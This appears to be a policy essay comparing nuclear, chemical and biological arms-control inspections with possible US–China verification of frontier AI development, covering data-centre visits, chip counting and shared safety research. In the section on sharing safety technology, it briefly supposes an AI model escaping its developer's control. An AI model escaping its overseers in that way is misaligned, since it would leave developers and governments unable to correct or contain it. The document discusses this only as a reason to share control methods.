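The United States and China have no treaty that lets them inspect each other's weapons. The nearest precedents are inspections between Washington and Moscow, between Argentina and Brazil, and by international agencies that inspect many countries. The earliest attempt at joint control failed completely.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to a UN commission of 12 countries. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, license the rest and send inspectors to look for violations. No country could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

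Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had. Baruch's plan would have left the Americans with the only bombs for years. Moscow also refused to give up the veto, its main protection in a UN where most members sided with Washington. Soviet officials said inspection could not be reconciled with national security, according to Time.

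On 30 December the commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further. Baruch's manner had not helped. Time reported during the talks that he treated the slightest suggested change as an outrage and gave Gromyko three days to agree.

Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, describes how Stalin approved a counter-proposal for "special inspection bodies" within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. But Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

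The order of concessions could cause the same trouble with AI. Under most American proposals, China would accept outside testing while the United States kept its lead and its chip controls. Chinese strategists who fear being locked into second place would probably see this much as Stalin saw Baruch's offer. But in 1946 only the United States had the bomb, whereas Chinese models are perhaps six to 12 months behind American ones, so both sides would have something to give up from the start.

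### How nuclear safeguards work

President Dwight Eisenhower tried a different approach in 1953. Instead of putting nuclear material under one world authority, governments would spread civilian nuclear technology to countries that promised not to build bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to help them and to check the promises. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty later obliged every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. NTI's *Treaty Verification* sets out the procedure, which in outline is:

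1. The government keeps accounts of the nuclear material at every site, much as a bank keeps track of money, and declares the sites and quantities to the agency.
2. Inspectors compare each building with its declared design.
3. They count, measure and sample the material to see whether it matches the accounts.
4. They leave seals, which show if anyone has opened a container, and cameras, which record while they are away.
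5. They come back, and ask the government to explain any discrepancy. If it cannot, the agency's board may report it to the Security Council.

In 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

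Inspectors also need to know how much missing material is worth worrying about. The agency calls this a "significant quantity": 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, explains that this is the approximate amount at which the agency can no longer rule out a bomb, though people often mistake it for the minimum a bomb needs. Critics cited in Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) think a bomb could take between one-eighth and half as much.

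For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting that one significant quantity is missing. For plutonium, that is 8 kilograms. Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. A government could get 8 kilograms by emptying four containers. Inspectors who checked containers at random would have to check 87 for a 90% chance of finding an empty one. Alternatively, the government could take 40 grams from every container, only 2% of its contents. A quick check would miss that, but precise measurements of a few containers would detect it. Inspectors therefore combine rough checks of many containers with precise measurements of a few.

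The scheme for replaying parts of an AI training run uses the same sort of sampling as nuclear inspection, but AI has no equivalent of the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats as enough for a bomb. The IAEA has used that figure for decades because the physics of plutonium does not change. If the amount needed for a bomb fell threefold every year, as the computation needed for a given AI capability may be doing, it would be less than 1 kilogram in two years, and the IAEA would have to replace most of its methods.

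### The two countries it barely inspects

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects only civilian sites that these countries choose to offer. It selects very few of those sites and does not police the countries' weapons programmes.

The American list excludes any site of direct national security significance, and the government can remove a site at any time. More than 250 facilities licensed by the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, have been on the list at some point. According to the NRC, the IAEA has inspected 12 of them since 1980 and has selected none for inspection since 2010. In China, safeguards in 2019 covered a power reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project. China has also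 signed an additional agreement with the IAEA, but Hiroshima for Peace says it gives inspectors no right to visit other sites. Across the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, safeguards covered ten selected facilities in 2024, according to Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA.

These visits were never meant to stop either country from building bombs. President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear sites to inspection in 1967 largely to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan, which feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not America's.

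OpenAI's leaders suggested the IAEA as a model. A watchdog that copied it closely would let the United States and China keep their own programmes closed while inspectors visited other countries. If the two countries opened their leading AI laboratories to inspection, they would be accepting something that neither has ever accepted from the IAEA.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared material in order. Their job was to check what Iraq had declared, and Iraq was meanwhile trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings on the same site and at secret sites elsewhere. Other governments learned how far Iraq had got only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept inspectors with much wider powers.

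The failure led governments to strengthen the system. Under the Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997, a country must also report work such as building centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors may visit many more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples. Joining the protocol is voluntary, and 142 states had brought it into force by September 2024, according to NTI.

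Even with these powers, the agency has no systematic way of finding a secret site, and Baker concludes that it depends on tips from national intelligence services. In a US–China body, most accusations against one founder would therefore come from the other's spies, and someone independent would still have to check them. In early 2003 the United States said that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The agency's inspectors, who were back in the country, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of this. The United States invaded anyway, and the inspectors turned out to be right.

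Inspection in North Korea failed mainly because governments did not enforce the rules. In 1992 the agency's samples showed that the country had probably separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and the board reported the country to the Security Council. A deal with Washington froze its plutonium plants from 1994, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had caught the false declaration within months, but no government was willing to accept the consequences of forcing North Korea to correct it.

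Military force can stop inspections. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) withdrew its inspectors. According to IAEA (2025), a report to the agency's board that November, the agency had reminded Iran that it aims to detect a missing significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. By the time of the report, inspectors had been unable to check Iran's stockpile for about five months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which lets members bomb suspicious data centres as a last resort, would risk the same result. An attack might destroy some chips, but the attacker would then know much less about the rest.

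The strengthened system still has a good record where countries accept it. Baker found no known major failure under the Additional Protocol or the later American–Soviet missile treaties, or in the worldwide network of sensors that detects nuclear tests. But a perfectly hidden violation would not appear in the record, and very few countries have seriously tried to cheat these stronger systems.

### Argentina and Brazil

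The closest precedent for a watchdog run by two rivals is the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. Both countries had military governments for much of the 1970s and early 1980s, and both built uranium enrichment plants in secret. They founded the agency in 1991 to check that neither was making a bomb.

ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes an organisation divided equally between Argentina and Brazil. Each country appoints two of the four members of the governing commission and six of the 12 senior staff, and the top two officials, one from each country, swap jobs every year. Inspectors from each country visit the other's sites. In 2024 they carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and 61 further visits to check the design of facilities. The agency found that both countries had kept their promises.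 ABACC reports that it carried out 119 inspections in 2025.

The even split between Brazil and Argentina has not caused the deadlock that seems likely in a US–China body. One reason is that neither country wanted a bomb by the time the inspectors arrived. Their presidents had visited each other's secret enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988, and in 1990 the two governments jointly renounced nuclear explosives. Game theorists would call this a stag hunt, because each country was willing to cooperate if it was sure the other would.

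The IAEA also inspects the same sites, often jointly with ABACC, under an agreement that Argentina, Brazil and the two agencies signed in December 1991. If Argentine and Brazilian officials covered for each other or could not agree, the IAEA would have its own measurements. A US–China body would need a similar outside check, and it is hard to think of an institution that both governments would trust to provide it.

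The agency's inspectors work in Argentina's and Brazil's nuclear industries and join inspections when called, which gives the agency experts without a large permanent staff. The two countries could accept this arrangement because their nuclear industries were not competing for the same customers. An AI body that did the same would send OpenAI engineers into Alibaba's laboratories, which neither company would tolerate.

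Commercial secrets have complicated nuclear inspections. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant to hide them from IAEA inspectors, saying the design was valuable. Brazil and the IAEA agreed that inspectors could check the pipes and valves around the machines without seeing the machines themselves. A network tap that showed the data passing between AI chips, but not the model running on them, would be a similar compromise.

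### Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements to limit long-range missiles and missile defences in 1972. They verified compliance almost entirely with satellites, because Moscow regarded inspections as spying. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its missiles from them.

The two governments also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private, usually twice a year, to discuss suspected violations. It settled some smaller complaints. When Moscow objected that shelters over American missile silos blocked its satellites' view, the Americans eventually made them smaller. The commission did much worse with the radar that American satellites spotted near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in 1983. The 1972 treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards, and Krasnoyarsk is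 far inland. Soviet officials denied for six years that it was a violation. They admitted it in 1989, after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy, and took the radar down.

#### Living beside a rival's factory

On-site inspections between the United States and the Soviet Union began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched.

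The Soviet Union was allowed to keep making a long-range missile, the SS-25, at a factory in Votkinsk. Its first stage looked so much like that of the banned SS-20 that satellites could not distinguish the two. The treaty therefore let up to 30 Americans live in Votkinsk and check what left the factory, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket plant in Utah. These inspections continued for 13 years.

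The worst dispute at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk came in March 1990, when Soviet officials sent out three missiles before American inspectors could X-ray them. The two governments then agreed on procedures, and inspections continued. The inspectors monitored a gate and had no general right to move around the factory. An AI agreement could similarly place inspectors outside a chip factory to count what leaves.

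Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. American spies and satellites later detected Russia testing a banned missile, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty. Russia denied it, and no court or referee could make it admit the violation. After five years of meetings failed to resolve the dispute, the United States left the treaty in 2019.

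#### Counting warheads without seeing them

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START, the last major US–Russian arms-control treaty, in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, within the range of 10 to 28 that Baker gives for treaties of this kind. Neither country needed the other's permission for an individual inspection, so the quotas worked as a fixed number of challenge inspections would in an AI treaty.

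On a typical visit, American inspectors landed in Russia and only then named the base they wanted to see. The base stopped moving missiles. The inspectors chose a missile, and Russian technicians removed its nose cone, with the warheads covered to hide their design. The Americans counted the covered objects and compared the total with the Russian declaration. Since the Russians did not know which missile the Americans would pick, they would have needed every declaration to be accurate to be sure of passing.

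The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspection agency, completed its full yearly plan despite the pandemic. *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, saying that Russia could not admit Americans to its nuclear sites while NATO countries sought its defeat in Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years.

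The treaty's limits outlasted its inspections for a time. Moscow said in 2023 that it would keep to them, and Washington never accused it of exceeding them, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, said that American intelligence could tell on its own whether Russia was keeping its promises. Trump nonetheless called the treaty "grossly violated" hours after it expired. The two countries have not agreed on a replacement. In February they discussed starting negotiations soon, but six months after the treaty expired they had no dialogue on the subject, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported.

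In *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, Albertson (2026) proposes a new treaty built around inspections and exchanges of information instead of numerical limits. The same approach could suit AI. If Washington and Beijing agreed to visit each other's data centres without limiting what happened there, neither would have a limit to break, and each would know more about the other's AI development. But the visits might frighten the country that turned out to be behind.

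The pandemic stopped the inspections, and Russia then refused to resume them because of a war unrelated to missile numbers. A dispute over Taiwan could similarly stop an AI inspectorate's work, so instruments that keep working when inspectors have to leave would be particularly valuable.

### Chemical plants and biological laboratories

The United States and China both already let international inspectors into private factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, has 193 member states. Its staff watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, and the United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. In a normal year they also make about 240 inspections of ordinary chemical plants, including American and Chinese ones, to check that plants such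 as pesticide factories are not making nerve agent.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for a US–China body than the IAEA in one respect, because both countries accept the same routine inspection rules. But they accepted them for a weapon that neither thought it needed. The rules also leave plenty of room to resist inspection. American law forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad and allows the president to refuse a challenge inspection on grounds of national security.

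No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. The threat of one may have deterred some cheating, but governments also have good reasons not to request one. The accuser would probably have to reveal intelligence, might face a request to inspect its own sites in return, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. The accused country would also have time to clean up, because it can keep inspectors out of the building for up to 108 hours after they enter the country.

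The country under inspection may also protect its secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers. This is tolerable at a chemical plant, because chemists can often find traces of a nerve agent after a clean-up. It would ruin an inspection of a data centre, where the evidence is on the computers and 108 hours would be more than enough to erase it. An AI treaty that copied these rules would need the developer to hand over fingerprints of its files before the inspection.

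In 2013 the United States and Russia jointly arranged for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and international teams removed or destroyed about 1,300 tonnes. The two rivals achieved this during Syria's civil war. But Syria cheated by not declaring everything, and investigators concluded that its air force dropped sarin, a nerve agent, on a rebel-held town in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. A founder of an AI body could protect itself or an ally in the same way unless the rules prevented it.

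The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, which Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American companies' secrets. AI resembles biology more than nuclear weapons in some ways, since the same laboratory can do good or harm and much of the value is in knowledge. The biological talks failed because negotiators could not balance transparency and privacy, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of nuclear, chemical and biological agreements, concludes that AI agreements will need that balance as well as robust verification.

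### Sharing safety without inspecting

Rivals have also helped make each other safer without inspections. In the 1960s the United States fitted some nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the code from arming the weapon. It then shared the technology with the Soviet Union, because an accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans too. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) contrasts this with the US decision not to share the technology with China or Pakistan. American and Soviet experts already knew one another, and the lack of similar contacts with China and Pakistan made cooperation harder. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to readiness if it trusted the locks.

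Similarly, a Chinese army with better tools for controlling AI agents might use agents in places where it would otherwise have been too cautious. RAND therefore suggests discussing risk management, red lines and incident reporting before technical methods. That would be safer, but it would leave out the nearest equivalent of the lock. If an American company discovered a reliable way to stop a model from escaping its developer's control, the United States would gain from Chinese companies using it, even if it helped them build better products.

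Rivals have also cooperated on research. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, where scientists from both blocs studied shared problems such as energy and pollution. It did no secret research, so there was little to steal. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* proposes a joint AI safety institute on this model, funded by the United States and China.

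The institute still exists, and China joined in 2002. But the Reagan administration withdrew American government support in 1982, partly over fears of Soviet spying, and a private American academy took over the membership. It would also be harder to limit an AI institute to non-secret work, because much of the most useful safety research needs access to the latest models, and leading American companies keep those closed. The AI institute could study Chinese open-weight models freely, so Chinese developers might reasonably ask why only their models were being studied.

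### What made inspection work

Inspection between rivals has worked best when the two sides were roughly equal and the things they limited were countable, government-owned, slow to change and kept in fairly few places.

| Condition | Nuclear arms control | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Countable objects | Missiles, covered warheads, kilograms of plutonium | Chips, but a given capability needs fewer each year |
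| Few sites | A few dozen missile sites under New START; over 1,300 sites under IAEA safeguards | Several hundred large data centres, and possibly many small ones later |
| Slow change | A missile lasts for decades | A model may be obsolete within months |
| Government ownership | Governments own the weapons | Companies own the models and most of the computers |
| Rough parity | Near-equality by the early 1970s | About 75% of leading computing power in the US, 15% in China |

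The number of sites to inspect is probably the smallest problem for now. IAEA staff worked at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024, while the UN panel's figures for computing power come from the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Baker estimates that inspecting data centres would cost no more than governments already accept for nuclear safeguards, on which the IAEA spent about $150 million in 2022. That estimate assumes dangerous training still needs thousands of specialised chips.

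Private ownership also need not prevent international inspection. Chemical weapons inspectors visit private plants every week because governments passed laws that require the owners to let them in. Chesterman (2026) argues in *Silicon Sovereigns* that international organisations such as the UN are badly suited to dealing directly with companies, but under this arrangement governments impose the obligation. A similar law for AI companies would have a precedent, though it would be harder to pass because they are richer and more influential than most chemical makers.

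The speed of change is a much worse problem. Soviet and American diplomats argued about the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years, and it was still standing at the end. An AI model might be replaced before a six-month dispute about it was settled. An AI body would need fixed deadlines for explanations and visits, and automatic consequences for missing them, which neither Washington nor Moscow ever accepted.

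Chesterman sees an even bigger difference in the history. When Eisenhower spoke in 1953, people had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and AI has produced nothing comparable. The Iraqi case supports his point, because governments had known that safeguards covered only declared sites but fixed the weakness only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb. The break-ins of 2026 are the closest AI has come to such a shock, and they led to an incident channel.

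Baker points out that the most effective nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones. The Americans and Soviets relied on satellites alone for 15 years, then let in inspectors to check medium-range missiles, and only later opened the bases of the long-range missiles on which their security depended. For AI, Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system whose powers governments can quickly extend when they become worried enough.

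### China and arms control

China mentions rough parity more often than any other condition. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States, so it could accept a freeze without accepting inferiority. China has at least 600 nuclear warheads and has added about 100 a year since 2023, according to *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (Tandon, 2026). The United States and Russia together have more than 80% of the world's warheads. When New START expired, a Chinese spokesman said it was "neither fair nor reasonable" to ask China to join disarmament talks at this stage.

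Trump has kept asking for a three-way treaty with China and Russia. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reported on his push and on China's reluctance in November. Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reported that the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, says serious arms control is impossible without China. The day after the US–Russia treaty expired, another American diplomat accused China of secret nuclear tests. Inspectors cannot check the claim on site because the treaty that would allow it, which the US and China both signed in 1996, has not taken effect.

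Beijing may have had reasons beyond fairness for refusing. Under a cap of 1,550 warheads, China could have kept building at its present rate for more than nine years. But inspection would have put it at a disadvantage immediately, because a country with a small arsenal relies on its enemy not knowing exactly where the missiles are. The larger power also learns more from an exchange of visits. China may have the same concerns about inspection of its AI chips, particularly if it has fewer good ones than Washington believes.

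China also has reason to be wary of American accusations. In 1993 the United States said that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and American warships followed it for weeks. Inspectors, with American experts present, searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. The United States refused to apologise. An independent inspectorate could have settled the matter sooner and with less humiliation, an argument China might find persuasive. The United States would have benefited too, since it had staked its credibility on faulty intelligence.

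China has a better record in multilateral bodies. It has been in the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1992 and in the Chemical Weapons Convention from the start, and it admits foreign inspectors to its chemical industry every year. It seems readier to accept inspection when the rules apply to everyone, the sites are civilian and the inspectors work for an international organisation. Commercial data centres could meet all three conditions. The laboratories where companies train their most advanced models are also formally civilian, but each government increasingly treats its own as a military asset. There is no recorded example of China opening a military asset to American inspectors.
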